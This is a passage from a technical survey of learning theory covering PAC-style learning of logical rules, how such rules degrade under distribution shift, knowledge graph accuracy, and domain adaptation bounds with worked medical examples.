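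This guarantee does not contain η. If a bird sleeps through feeding time, the hidden fact can prevent a proof that it flies, but hiding a fact cannot make a proof succeed for a bird that does not fly. Heavy masking therefore makes the algorithm reject more true queries without making it accept more false ones. The additional rules may also have exceptions, and the number of rules does not affect the bound because the algorithm tests their combined effect on each example.

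*Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) extends the method to rules about infinitely many individuals. No finite example can show that such a rule is true of all of them. But if the query is about named individuals, any individuals not named in the query or the background knowledge are interchangeable. The algorithm therefore needs to check the rules only for the named individuals and k arbitrary others, where k is the largest number of variables in any rule. For instance, to prove that Logan is a graduate student from the rule that everyone except Charles is one, it needs to consider only Charles, Logan and one other person.

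For each example, the algorithm checks whether the background rules, the visible facts and the denial of the query contradict one another for such a group. It estimates the query's validity as the fraction of examples with a contradiction. About 740 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that this estimate exceeds the true validity by no more than 5 percentage points. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) applies implicit learning to queries about what one agent knows of another's beliefs.

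Belle and Juba's implicit learning algorithm cannot answer queries about all individuals, such as whether all squirrels are grey. Implicit learning also produces separate proofs for separate examples, so, as Juba notes in 2019, it gives people no list of learned rules to inspect.

### Query-driven learning

Query-driven learning produces explicit rules, but only those that help prove a particular query. Juba introduced this approach in 2019 for a finite set of individuals. In October 2026, Ge and Juba extended it to queries about every individual in an infinite domain. Their method works with the general rules instead of listing each instance. This saves a great deal of work even in a finite domain, since a rule with three variables has a billion instances when there are 1,000 individuals.

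The algorithm applies these steps to a query.

1. If no example shows a violation of the query, accept the query as a learned rule.
2. Otherwise, check whether the query is merely a special case or a weaker version of a background rule.
3. If it is not, choose a statement L from the background rules, such as "x lives in trees", and repeat the procedure for the two weaker queries "the query or L" and "the query or not L". Together, proofs of both prove the query, because L is either true or false.

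Ge and Juba illustrate this with the query "all squirrels are grey" and two background rules, that squirrels live in trees and that they eat nuts. In the examples, some nut-eaters are not grey, but all the tree-dwellers are. The algorithm can therefore learn that tree-dwellers are grey and, because squirrels live in trees, conclude that all squirrels are grey.

The algorithm would look for this proof only if some example showed a squirrel that was not grey. Otherwise, step 1 would accept the query at once. Step 1 would also accept a query about facts that no example shows, so the guarantee needs an η above zero for the query as well as for the rules that might support it. This method treats the absence of visible counterexamples as evidence, whereas implicit learning counts only positive support.

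With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns no proof if "the background knowledge implies the query" is not (1 − ε)-valid. If perfectly valid additional rules would complete a proof of limited complexity, it returns a proof in which the learned rules, taken together, are (1 − ε)-valid. The errors of individual rules do not accumulate, because the analysis treats the whole set as one formula. However, a single visible counterexample excludes a rule. Ge and Juba note that tolerating a few counterexamples would generally bring back a bound that grows with the number of learned rules, and they leave open whether a tighter bound is possible.

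The number of examples required is of the order of

(N^(s−1) ln N + ln(1/δ))/(ηε), for s ≥ 2.

N is the number of different basic statements, such as "x lives in trees", that the proof search uses. The space bound s is the number of formulas that one must keep in memory at once to check the proof. The term N^(s−1) ln N accounts for the number of sets of rules that the search might accept, and has the same role as ln|H| in the bound for a finite class.

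The formula omits a constant factor, so the following figures are useful only for comparison. They start from N = 20, s = 2, η = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Change | Examples, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| None | 63,000 |
| δ from 0.05 to 0.005 | 65,000 |
| η from 0.1 to 0.05 | 126,000 |
| ε from 0.01 to 0.005 | 126,000 |
| N from 20 to 40 | 151,000 |
| s from 2 to 3 | 1,200,000 |

Greater confidence requires few additional examples, but allowing more complex proofs requires many more. The running time also grows quickly with the space limit s, since it is proportional to N^(2(s−1)) times the number of examples. Ge and Juba suggest starting with a small s and increasing it when the search fails. They cite measurements by Ansótegui and colleagues, who found that many industrial logic problems need less space than difficult random ones.

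## What a changed distribution does to a learned knowledge base

The guarantees for learned rules hold for situations drawn from the same distribution P as the examples. The cases where a system applies a rule can follow a different distribution even when the world has not changed, because the system may apply the rule to only some of the cases it was tested on.

### Selected cases

Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a pacemaker, and half of these pacemakers are safe in an MRI scanner. The rule "no patient with a pacemaker may enter the MRI scanner" is false for 1% of all patients, so it is 0.99-valid. But the hospital needs the rule only for patients with pacemakers, and it is wrong for half of them.

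In general, let a rule be (1 − ε)-valid under P, and let A be a property with probability P(A) > 0. Among the situations with property A, the rule fails with probability

Pr[rule is false | A] = Pr[rule is false and A] / P(A) ≤ ε / P(A).

The inequality holds because the exceptions with property A cannot be more probable than all exceptions together. The two sides are equal when every exception has property A, as in the pacemaker example, where 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. If P(A) is at most ε, the bound gives no guarantee. For example, ten 0.99-valid rules give a conclusion that is 0.90-valid, so ε = 0.1 and there is no guarantee for any group that makes up 10% of patients or less.

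Asking only about situations with property A therefore already shifts the distribution. Those situations become 1/P(A) times as probable as before, and all others get probability zero.

The hospital can obtain a guarantee for a group by testing the rule on enough of its members. About 300 complete records without a violation are enough to certify a rule as 0.99-valid for patients in general. To certify it as 0.99-valid for the 2% with pacemakers, the hospital needs about 15,000 such records, because only about 300 of them will come from pacemaker patients. It could instead collect 300 records from pacemaker patients directly, but then it must know beforehand that pacemakers matter. For 95% confidence in a thousand groups at once, it would need about 990 records from each group.

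A knowledge base can also contain rules for special cases. In *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction*, Michael (2014) gives the example of a rule that high fever near a swamp suggests malaria, which overrides a rule that high fever in winter suggests flu. The overriding rule helps only if somebody has identified the special case and the rule is accurate there.

### Rules true for want of cases

An if-then rule is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion does not. If C occurs in 1% of situations, "if C then D" is true in at least 99% of them, or at least 0.99-valid, whatever D is. For example, if 1% of patients have a new implant, "patients with the implant may enter the scanner" and "patients with the implant may not enter the scanner" are both at least 0.99-valid.

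For each patient with the implant, exactly one of these rules is false, so their error rates add up to the proportion of patients who have it. If that proportion rises from 1% to 50%, at least one of the rules will be wrong for at least 25% of all patients. If the implant is never safe in a scanner, the error rate of the rule that permits entry rises from 1% to 50%. A knowledge base that contains both rules also contradicts itself about every patient with the implant, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

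Testing does not reliably remove such rules. If only 0.1% of patients have the implant, a sample of 300 patients has about a 74% chance of including none of them, in which case both rules pass. The query-driven algorithm of Ge and Juba would also accept either rule. Accepting either is correct under P, where both are at least 0.999-valid. But a knowledge base could record how many examples met each rule's condition, so that people can tell which rules have really been tested.

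### Rules from different sources

If rules come from sources with different distributions, even rules that have no exceptions can lead to a conclusion that is always wrong.

Suppose a city hospital gives implant cards only to patients with pacemakers, so the rule "a patient with an implant card has a pacemaker" is perfectly valid there. At a rural hospital, all the pacemakers are old models, so the rule "a patient with a pacemaker may not enter the scanner" is also perfectly valid there. The two error rates add up to zero, but if the city hospital implants only pacemakers that are safe in a scanner, the two rules together imply that its card holders may not enter, which is false for every one of them.

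The hospitals could pool their records and test both rules on the combined sample. Both rules would then be tested on the same distribution, but it would match neither hospital's. If each hospital supplies half of the patients, a conclusion with an error rate of at most 1% in the pool can have an error rate of up to 2% in the city, because all the errors could fall among the city's patients. With twenty equally large hospitals, the error rate at any one of them could be as high as 20%.

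### Changes in what the records show

The masking process can change while the patients and their pacemakers stay the same. Suppose a rule fails for 1% of patients and half of these exceptions are visible in the records, so 0.5% of records show a violation. The hospital then installs new software that lacks the field for the pacemaker model. Now only one exception in a hundred is visible, and 0.01% of records show a violation. Anyone monitoring visible violations would think the rule had become fifty times as accurate, although it still fails for 1% of patients.

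Certification weakens in the same way. If the share of exceptions visible in the records falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, 3,000 records without a visible violation certify a rule as only 0.90-valid instead of 0.99-valid.

Missing facts also determine when a rule can make a prediction. Michael describes a patient record with seven measurements, the third and sixth of which are missing. One rule computes the third by adding the square roots of the fifth and seventh, which are 4 and 9. The result, 5, is correct. Another rule computes the sixth by subtracting half of the fifth from the third. This rule abstains while the third measurement is missing. Once the system has filled in the 5, the rule predicts 5 − 4/2 = 3, but the true value is −7. The rule may have looked accurate on incomplete records only because it rarely made a prediction.

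Michael proves that a system can chain rules in any order and still keep the total error within the sum of their individual error rates, if each rule has a guarantee on complete records, where it can never abstain. If the guarantees hold only for incomplete records, some orders can produce an error in every record, even when applying all the rules at once to the original records would keep the total error within that sum. His proof uses a list containing a single record, so it does not show how often this happens.

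Avoiding chains altogether also has a drawback. In another of Michael's examples, two measurements are always equal, a third is their product, and each record shows only one of the two equal ones. A system that first fills in the missing measurement and then multiplies is always right. Michael proves that no set of rules applied all at once can match this if a rule may not withdraw a prediction when more facts become visible.

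Michael's remedy is to learn in rounds. After each round, the system fills in its predictions and learns new rules from the updated records, so each rule's guarantee covers the kind of record the system will use it on. The early rounds must be extremely accurate, because their mistakes can act as worst-case noise in the training data of later rounds. In his proof, the error allowed in round k of d is ε^(c^(d−k)), where ε is a small number and c is a constant. If ε is 0.01 and c is 2, the last of three rounds may err on 1% of records, the second on 0.01% and the first on 0.000001%. The guarantee extends to new records only if the same facts go missing in the same way as before.

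### How much the error can grow

A limit on the density ratio also limits the error under Q. Suppose ten rules, each 0.999-valid under P, entail a conclusion. The conclusion is then false in at most 1% of situations under P. If no situation is more than 20 times as probable under Q as under P, then neither is the set of situations in which the conclusion is false, so the conclusion is false in at most 20% of situations under Q.

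The factor of 20 applies only once, however long the proof is. Raising each rule's error rate from 0.1% to 2% and adding up the ten rates gives the same 20%. To keep the error below 1% under Q, the hospital would have to certify an error below 0.05% under P, which takes about 6,000 complete records that violate none of the ten rules, instead of 300.

The ratio applies to whole situations, so it can be very large. Suppose each situation contains five independent patients, and patients of a certain kind are 20 times as common under Q. A situation with five such patients is then 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as probable. For a rule about individual patients, it is better to apply the ratio to each patient, because the probability that at least one of the five is an exception then rises by a factor of at most 20.

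A change in masking leaves the density ratio at 1, because the complete situations are as probable as before. The rule's true error rate then stays the same, but the evidence for it gets weaker.

### Wrong conclusions in relational data

In a large network of people, a single exception to a rule can lead to many false conclusions. *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains* (Kuželka, Wang and colleagues, 2018) therefore bounds the number of false facts a system infers, instead of the probability that a rule is false somewhere.

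The analysis assumes that the training and test samples come from one large hidden network. The training sample consists of people chosen uniformly at random, together with all the facts about them and their relations to one another. The test sample is chosen in the same way, but the system sees only some of its facts. A rule's accuracy is the proportion of groups of k people in which it holds.

A rule can be highly accurate by this measure and still lead to many false conclusions. Suppose exactly one person in a population of a million has a trait, and the rule is "if X has the trait, then Y has the trait". Only pairs that include this person violate the rule, so it holds in 99.9998% of pairs. But once the system learns who has the trait, classical logic leads it to infer, falsely, that the other 999,999 people have it too.

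A more plausible rule can lead to as many false conclusions through a long chain of inferences. Suppose the million people form a line in which each person is linked to the next, only the first has the trait, and the rule is that if a person has the trait, so does the next person they are linked to. The rule fails for only one pair out of about 500 billion, the first and second people in the line. Yet the system again draws 999,999 false conclusions, because each one supplies the premise for the next.

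Attaching weights to rules does not necessarily help. Markov logic networks, a common method for reasoning with uncertain rules, are often used to find the most probable set of facts. Kuželka and colleagues point out that this can produce just as many errors in both examples.

They propose two weaker forms of inference. The first, k-entailment, accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the rules and the visible facts about at most k people, and these facts do not contradict the rules. 2-entailment makes one error instead of 999,999 in the line of people. It still makes all 999,999 errors in the example without links, because each false conclusion involves only two people.

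If the rules fail in a fraction e of groups and the test sample has n people, the number of false conclusions under k-entailment is at most

e × nᵏ × kᵃ,

where a is the number of people that each concluded fact mentions. Every false conclusion must come from a group in which the rules fail. There are at most e × nᵏ such groups, and each can yield at most kᵃ facts.

This bound can become useless as the network grows, even if accuracy on small groups stays the same, because the system reasons about more people at once. For k = 2, a = 1 and e = 0.000002, it allows 4 false conclusions about 1,000 people. For a million people, it allows 4 million, which is more than the number of possible conclusions. Kuželka and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier experiments, in which classical reasoning worked well with small amounts of test evidence but could not compete with other methods when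 there was more. The problem does not arise when each conclusion mentions k people. For conclusions about pairs, such as who likes which film, at most a fraction 4e of all possible facts are false conclusions, however large the network is.

The other form of inference, voting entailment, requires support from many groups. A conclusion about one person needs at least γn supporting pairs, where γ is a threshold that the user chooses. With a million people and γ = 0.01, that is 10,000 pairs. In the example of the rare trait, each false conclusion has only one supporting pair, so the system accepts none of them, although the general bound allows 400 errors. But the system also rejects true conclusions with little support, such as the conclusion that someone smokes when the only support is five friends who smoke.

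In practice, e must be estimated from the training sample. A sample of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, but because these overlap, they count as only 5,000 independent pairs in the proof. If a rule fixed in advance has no violations in such a sample, then with 95% confidence the expected proportion of false conclusions about pairs is at most about 0.24%. This bound still allows 240,000 false conclusions for another 10,000 people from the same network.

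The bound requires uniform sampling. A company that recruits test users through their friends gets a sample with more links than a random one, which can allow longer chains of inference. Kuželka and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling is not always possible or desirable, and leave other kinds of sampling to future work.

### Large knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Washington DC, capital of, USA). NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, built one from web pages and used its earlier output to learn more. According to *KGEval* (2016), automatically built graphs such as NELL and Knowledge Vault hold millions of beliefs, many of them incorrect. Learning from its own output changes the source of a system's training examples, because they now include its earlier errors. If every round of learning reproduced the errors in its examples and also got 5%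 of the beliefs that would otherwise be correct wrong, only about 60% of the beliefs from the tenth round would be correct (0.95¹⁰).

People estimate a graph's accuracy by checking a random sample of its triples by hand. If 340 out of 400 are correct, the estimate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.5 percentage points. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes ways to reduce the work. Cluster sampling selects groups of triples, such as all those about one person, so the checker does not have to research a new subject for each triple. A two-stage version checks only some of the triples in each selected group. Stratification divides the graph into parts within which accuracy is likely to be similar, then samples from each part.

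*KGEval* instead uses logical connections between beliefs. For example, if a stadium is located in Detroit, Detroit must be a place. In a small fragment with eight beliefs, the method reaches the true accuracy of 75% after people have checked only three. *KGEval* criticises random sampling for ignoring such connections and often giving poor estimates. However, a simple random sample is still unbiased, so ignoring the connections wastes effort and widens the intervals. Inferring whether unchecked beliefs are correct can introduce bias if the connections have exceptions.

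All these estimates average accuracy over the stored triples, but users do not query all triples equally often. Suppose that 95% of a graph's triples state what kind of thing something is, with 99% accuracy, and 5% state where stadiums are, with 60% accuracy. The graph is about 97% accurate overall, but someone who asks only where stadiums are will get wrong answers 40% of the time. Separate estimates for each relation, which *KGEval* recommends, would reveal this difference.

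Other models predict which triples are missing from a graph. The first PAC-Bayes bounds for them come from Lee, Hwang and Whang (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Knowledge Graph Representation Learning*. They assume a finite set of M triples, each either true or false, from which the learner receives m at random without replacement. Every entity and relation must appear in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

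error on all M triples ≤ training error + √((1 − m/M) × (2KL + ln(4θ/δ)) / (2m)).

Here the training error also includes correct answers that win by only a small margin, KL again measures how far training has moved the model from its prior, and θ depends only on m and M. The factor 1 − m/M shrinks the bound as the training set approaches the full set. But the error on the left side of the bound includes the training triples, whose answers the model has already seen. If 80% of the triples are in the training set and the model makes no mistakes on them, a 5% error on all triples means a 25% error on the rest.

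In experiments on three knowledge graphs, Lee and colleagues found that the gap between the training error and the error on all triples grew with the size of the weights and the number of layers, as their theory predicts. This supports using the theory to guide model design. However, they chose the training triples at random, so the experiments do not test the theory under distribution shift. In a real graph, the missing facts may be mostly about obscure people and places, in which case the known facts are not a random sample of all facts.

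Hwang, Lee and Whang (2025), in *Stability and Generalization Capability of Subgraph Reasoning Models*, study models that judge a triple from the part of the graph around it, in the case where the test graph differs from the training graph. They measure how consistent a model's outputs remain when that part changes, and prove a link between this stability and the gap between training and test performance. A stable model can still be inaccurate on a new graph, because a triple there may have a different correct answer from a training triple with similar surroundings.

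New relations are a further difficulty, because a model that learned about "capital of" may have no representation of "twinned with". *HYPER* (2025) tested models on graphs in which between 25% and 100% of the test triples involved relations absent from training. HCNet, an existing model designed to handle new entities, performed poorly at 25% and substantially worse as the proportion rose. The paper's new model, also called HYPER, performed consistently well. Training on more graphs did not always help. A version of another model, ULTRA, did much worse after training on 50 graphs than after training on three.

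## Limits on any guarantee, and bounds based on distance

A classifier has no evidence about any kind of scan that P never produces, just as a knowledge-graph model has none about a new relation. This limits what any learner can guarantee.

### Inputs missing from the training data

Suppose rare scans never occurred under P but still made up 20% of scans under Q. A learner receives labelled scans from P and unlabelled scans from Q, and must label every scan.

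1. Take any labelling f of the scans. Let g be the labelling that agrees with f on routine and unusual scans and gives the opposite label to every rare scan.
2. The labelled examples contain no rare scans, so they are equally probable whether f or g is correct. The scans from Q have no labels, so the same is true of them.
3. The learner therefore produces the same classifier h in both cases, or, if it makes random choices, each classifier with the same probability.
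4. On each rare scan, h is wrong under exactly one of the two labellings. Its error on rare scans under f and its error on them under g add up to 20%.
5. Under at least one of the labellings, its expected error is therefore 10% or more.

Extra examples do not lower this limit. A learner that tosses a coin for each rare scan adds exactly 10 percentage points to its expected overall error, whereas one that always answers "no nodule" could get every rare scan wrong and add 20.

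The proof requires both labellings to be possible, so it fails if knowledge about the labels rules one out. If the correct rule is known to be a threshold on width, and spots between 2 and 10 millimetres show that the threshold is near 6, then a spot of 15 millimetres is positive even though P never produces one. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), guarantees under covariate shift require either that the inputs from P and Q overlap or that the labelling has a known parametric form, such as a threshold.

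Even when P and Q overlap, a classifier's error under Q can be 100%, however small it is under P. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that this happens when Q concentrates on a single input that the classifier gets wrong. A spammer can cause this by repeatedly sending the same misclassified image. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the classifier refuse some inputs.

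### Changed labels

Concept shift is even harder to notice than a new kind of input. The probability of drawing any given unlabelled sample from Q depends only on how Q distributes the inputs. If the labels change but the distribution of inputs does not, every possible sample is as likely as before, so no test on unlabelled inputs can detect the change, however large the sample. For example, a laboratory that compared old and new slides of the reclassified thyroid tumour would have found no difference.

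The argument with f and g applies here too. If the labels may have changed on a set of inputs with probability q under Q, a learner without labels from Q cannot guarantee an error below q/2. If they may have changed anywhere, the limit is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Every useful bound on the error under Q must therefore assume something about the labels.

### The total variation bound

The simplest assumption is that the labels stay the same. The inputs that h gets wrong then form a single event, and no event's probability can differ between P and Q by more than the total variation distance. Therefore

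error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + TV(P, Q).

In the three-kinds example, the bound is 2.4% + 40% = 42.4%, while the true error under Q is 15.5%. The bound is loose because it allows for errors on every non-routine scan, and a classifier with an error of 2.4% under P cannot be wrong about all of them. As calculated earlier, its error under Q could be at most about 24.7%.

A density ratio of at most 20 gives a similar bound here, 20 × 2.4% = 48%. But if the error under P were only 0.1%, the density ratio bound would fall to 2%, while the total variation bound would still be 40.1%. Better training reduces only the first term of the total variation bound, the error under P.

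*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) extends the bound to changed labels by adding the probability, under P, that an input's label has changed. If doctors had relabelled 3% of the scans, the bound would rise from 42.4% to 45.4%.

Total variation is also hard to estimate from samples. In the three-kinds example it depends only on three proportions, but real scans hardly ever repeat exactly. Two samples of 10,000 scans from the same hospital would probably have no scan in common, so comparing them by exact matches would make their distributions look completely different, although the distance between them is 0.

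### Counting only the differences that matter

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a distance that ignores differences the classifier's class H cannot express. Two rules in H disagree on some set of inputs, and the divergence compares the probabilities of such sets:

d(P, Q) = 2 × the largest value of |Pr_P[h ≠ h′] − Pr_Q[h ≠ h′]| over all h and h′ in H.

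Their bound also contains λ, the smallest total error that a single rule in H can achieve on the two distributions:

λ = the smallest value of error_P(h) + error_Q(h) over all h in H.

For every h in H,

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

The factor of 2 in the divergence is a convention. Ben-David (2012) omits it in the slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, so his version of the bound has no ½. The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ.

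1. If h is wrong about an input, then either h* is wrong about it or the two rules disagree. So error_Q(h) ≤ error_Q(h*) + Pr_Q[h ≠ h*].
2. Both rules belong to H, so Pr_Q[h ≠ h*] ≤ Pr_P[h ≠ h*] + ½d(P, Q).
3. The rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_P[h ≠ h*] ≤ error_P(h) + error_P(h*).
4. Together, these inequalities give the bound, because error_P(h*) + error_Q(h*) = λ.

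The proof does not assume that the labels stay the same. If they change, λ includes the cost.

If every photograph of a cat or dog has a red pixel under P and a yellow one under Q, the total variation distance between P and Q is 1. If the photographs are otherwise alike and no rule in H uses that pixel, the divergence is 0. But if H contains both the correct classifier and one that reverses the correct answer when the pixel is yellow, the two disagree on every photograph from Q and none from P. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound is useless. A smaller class can reduce the divergence, but it may no longer contain a rule that works under both distributions, in which case λ rises.

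In the three-kinds example, suppose H contains both the classifier and a perfect rule, so λ = 0. The two disagree on 2.4% of scans under P and 15.5% under Q, so half the divergence is at least 13.1 percentage points and at most the total variation distance, which is 40 points. The bound is therefore between 15.5% and 42.4%, depending on what other rules H contains.

### What unlabelled data can measure

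A hospital can estimate error_P(h) from labelled scans. Estimating the divergence requires no labels, since one can check where two rules disagree without knowing which is right. The number of scans needed depends on the VC dimension of the sets on which rules disagree, not on P or Q. For width thresholds, these sets are ranges of widths, which have VC dimension 2. A general formula that Urner (2013) quotes in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* requires about 154,000 scans from each distribution to estimate half the divergence to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. An argument specific to ranges requires only about 3,500.

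Computing the divergence from those scans is hard because it involves a search over all pairs of rules. Halfspaces, which are rules that flag a scan if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold, can typically divide 1,000 scans with 20 numerical features in about 7 × 10⁴¹ ways. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that all known algorithms for such distances take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees. A quicker, incomplete search gives only a lower limit on the divergence, which cannot be used to calculate an upper bound on the error.

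A hospital cannot estimate λ from unlabelled scans alone, however many it has, because λ depends on the labels under Q. With labelled scans from Q it could estimate λ, but it could also measure the classifier's error under Q directly and would not need the bound. In practice, anyone using the bound assumes that λ is small, meaning that some rule in the class works well under both distributions.

A better algorithm could not remove the λ term. Suppose the inputs follow the same distribution under P and Q, some rule in H is perfect under P, and the labels under Q may have flipped on a set with probability 6%. Then λ is at most 6% either way, but no learner can guarantee an error below 3%. Letting the learner reject the whole test set does not help if it must accept whenever the input distributions match. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that such learners cannot avoid error of order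 λ.

Being unable to observe λ also causes problems for a popular method of adaptation, which Ben-David describes as finding features in which P and Q look similar and a classifier still works well under P. Such features, which *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls widely used, make the first two terms of the bound small but can make λ large. Suppose nodules look bright on an old scanner and dark on a new one, healthy tissue looks the opposite way, and half of the scans from each machine show a nodule. If the only feature is whether the spot is bright or dark, its distribution is identical on both machines, but a classifier that flags bright spots is always right on the old scanner and always wrong on the new one.

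### Which assumptions are indispensable

Covariate shift is often a more plausible assumption than a small divergence or a small λ, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it cannot replace either one, whatever algorithm the learner uses. Width thresholds are enough to show why.

A learner can fail under covariate shift even when the divergence is small. Suppose an old scanner records spot widths only in odd numbers of micrometres and a new one only in even numbers. Each produces 1,000 different widths with equal probability, and the two sets alternate along the scale. Any range of widths contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even values, so its probability differs between the scanners by at most 0.1 percentage points. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no width occurs on both machines. All the old scanner's spots are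 harmless, but the new scanner's could be all harmless or all dangerous, and the learner sees the same data either way. Its errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so its expected error is at least 50% in one of them. If the new scanner's spots are dangerous, λ is close to 1, because a threshold that is right about one machine is wrong about the other.

In the next example, covariate shift holds and λ is small, but the divergence is large. Suppose the old scanner produces spots of all sizes, all harmless, and the new one produces only spots as wide as the largest 1% from the old. The recorded widths still alternate between odd and even. If the new scanner's spots are harmless, a rule that never flags anything is perfect on both scanners. If they are dangerous, a rule that flags the widest spots is perfect on the new scanner and wrong on 1% of the old scanner's spots. So λ is at most 1% in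 either case, but the learner's error is again at least 50% in one of them.

The bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient for a guarantee, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. The counterexamples are worst cases, and few doctors would believe that danger depends on whether a width is odd or even. But covariate shift does not rule this out, so a guarantee needs a further assumption that does. Requiring that P can produce every input is not enough. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that one could give each missing point a tiny probability without changing the outcome.

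### How many examples covariate shift can require

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) considers a case in which P covers Q well, with no input more than twice as probable under Q as under P. The learner also knows that all inputs from Q have the same label, so one labelled example from Q would be enough to achieve zero error.

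Without that example, the task can be extremely hard. Suppose there are N possible inputs, half positive and half negative, with no discernible pattern. P is uniform over all of them, and Q is uniform over either the positives or the negatives. Given a labelled sample from P and an unlabelled sample from Q, the learner can tell which half Q covers only if some input appears in both samples.

This is a version of the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Repeats become likely when the number of draws is roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Urner proves that if ε + δ is at most 1/4, no algorithm can succeed with fewer than √(N ln 2) − 1 examples in total. That is about 850 examples with 20 yes/no features, and about 9 × 10¹⁴ with 100. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled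 inputs from Q, but the total must still be large.

The result is consistent with the divergence bound. If H contains only "always positive" and "always negative", the two rules disagree on every input under both P and Q, so the divergence is zero. But each rule misclassifies half of P, so λ is 1/2 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Assuming that similar inputs have the same label rules out such irregular labellings, but this helps mainly when there are few features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and inputs with different labels are at least 1/3 apart, Urner's lower bound on the number of examples needed is still about 870,000 for 20 features and 890 million for 30.

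The guarantee is much better with a single feature. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose inputs with different labels are at least 0.1 apart, and no interval of length 0.1 is more than 20 times as probable under Q as under P. Urner's theorem then limits the expected error under Q to about 0.7% with 10,000 labelled examples from P and no data from Q. With five features, boxes with sides of 0.1 replace the intervals, and inputs with different labels must be at least about 0.22 apart. The same limit then requires 100 million examples.

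### Discrepancy distance

The divergence applies only to yes/no rules. Urner credits Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) with extending it to rules that output numbers and to other measures of loss. Their discrepancy distance uses the average loss of one rule in H measured against another. It is the largest difference in this average between P and Q, over all pairs of rules in H. For predicted tumour widths, the loss could be the squared difference between two predictions. For yes/no rules scored by disagreement, the discrepancy equals half the divergence.

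They also replace λ. If h_P is the best rule in H under P and h_Q the best under Q, their bound for yes/no rules is

error_Q(h) ≤ error_Q(h_Q) + Pr_P[h ≠ h_P] + disc(P, Q) + Pr_P[h_P ≠ h_Q].

Suppose the same rule is best under both distributions and has an error of 5% under each. For that rule, the new bound is 5% plus the discrepancy. The bound with λ is 15% plus the discrepancy, because λ adds 10%.

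But the new bound can be worse. Suppose H contains one rule with 0% error under P and 1% under Q, and another with 50% error under P and 0% under Q. Then λ is 1%, but the best rule under P and the best under Q disagree on half of all inputs from P, which adds 50 percentage points to the new bound. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues therefore call the two bounds incomparable.

### Transfer exponents

Bounds that add a fixed distance can remain high even when learning under P is enough to learn under Q. Suppose P produces spot widths uniformly from 0 to 10 millimetres, Q produces only widths from 5 to 6, and the correct threshold lies in that range. Half the divergence is 0.9, because the range from 5 to 6 has probability 0.1 under P and 1 under Q. Yet a learned threshold's error under Q is at most ten times its error under P, so enough examples from P make both errors as small as desired. *A No-Free-Lunch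 Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) makes the same criticism of bounds with discrepancy terms, which may not approach zero even when a classifier trained on data from the target distribution would approach the best possible error.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent describes how errors shrink together. It uses excess error, the amount by which a rule's error exceeds that of h_P under the same distribution. The transfer exponent from P to Q is ρ if there is a constant C such that every rule in H satisfies

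(excess error under Q)^ρ ≤ C × excess error under P.

In the example above, ρ = 1 and C = 10. An error of 0.1% under P then guarantees an error of at most 1% under Q, whereas the divergence bound would be above 90%.

A larger ρ means that examples from P are less useful. Suppose P and Q cover the same range of widths, with the correct threshold in the middle. Q is uniform, but P's density is proportional to the distance from the threshold, so P produces few widths near it. The density ratio has no upper limit, but the error under Q is still only √(error under P / 2). Therefore ρ = 2, and an error of 0.02% under P gives 1% under Q. To halve the error under Q, the error under P must fall to a quarter, which takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

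The exponent depends on the direction of transfer. In the last example, a threshold learned under Q with 1% error has only 0.02% error under P. Total variation and the divergence are the same in both directions, so they cannot reflect this difference.

If h_P itself does badly under Q, more examples from P do not help, though some labelled examples from Q can be valuable. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a learner can, without knowing ρ, do about as well as the better of the two sources allows. But ρ describes what happens as errors approach zero, so a finite sample cannot establish its value.

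### Recent alternatives to worst-case assumptions

The limits above treat every labelling that fits the data as equally relevant. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead puts a probability distribution over combinations of P, Q and the correct classifier. It uses entropy to measure how uncertain the labels under Q remain after the learner has seen its samples, and proves that this entropy gives a lower bound on the error of any learner.

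Suppose again that P never produces rare scans, and that the data leave only f and g possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A learner that follows f has a 10% chance of being wrong about the 20% of scans that are rare, so its expected error is 2%, instead of the worst-case limit of 10%. However, the 90% depends on the probabilities assumed at the start, which the samples cannot confirm. If g is correct, the learner is wrong about every rare scan.

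*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the worst-case setting but lets the learner query the labels of chosen inputs from the support of P before seeing any test inputs, and later abstain on individual test inputs. For halfspaces, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that makes no assumptions about P or Q, although the labels must still follow the same halfspace under both.

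## Reweighting examples when the change can be estimated

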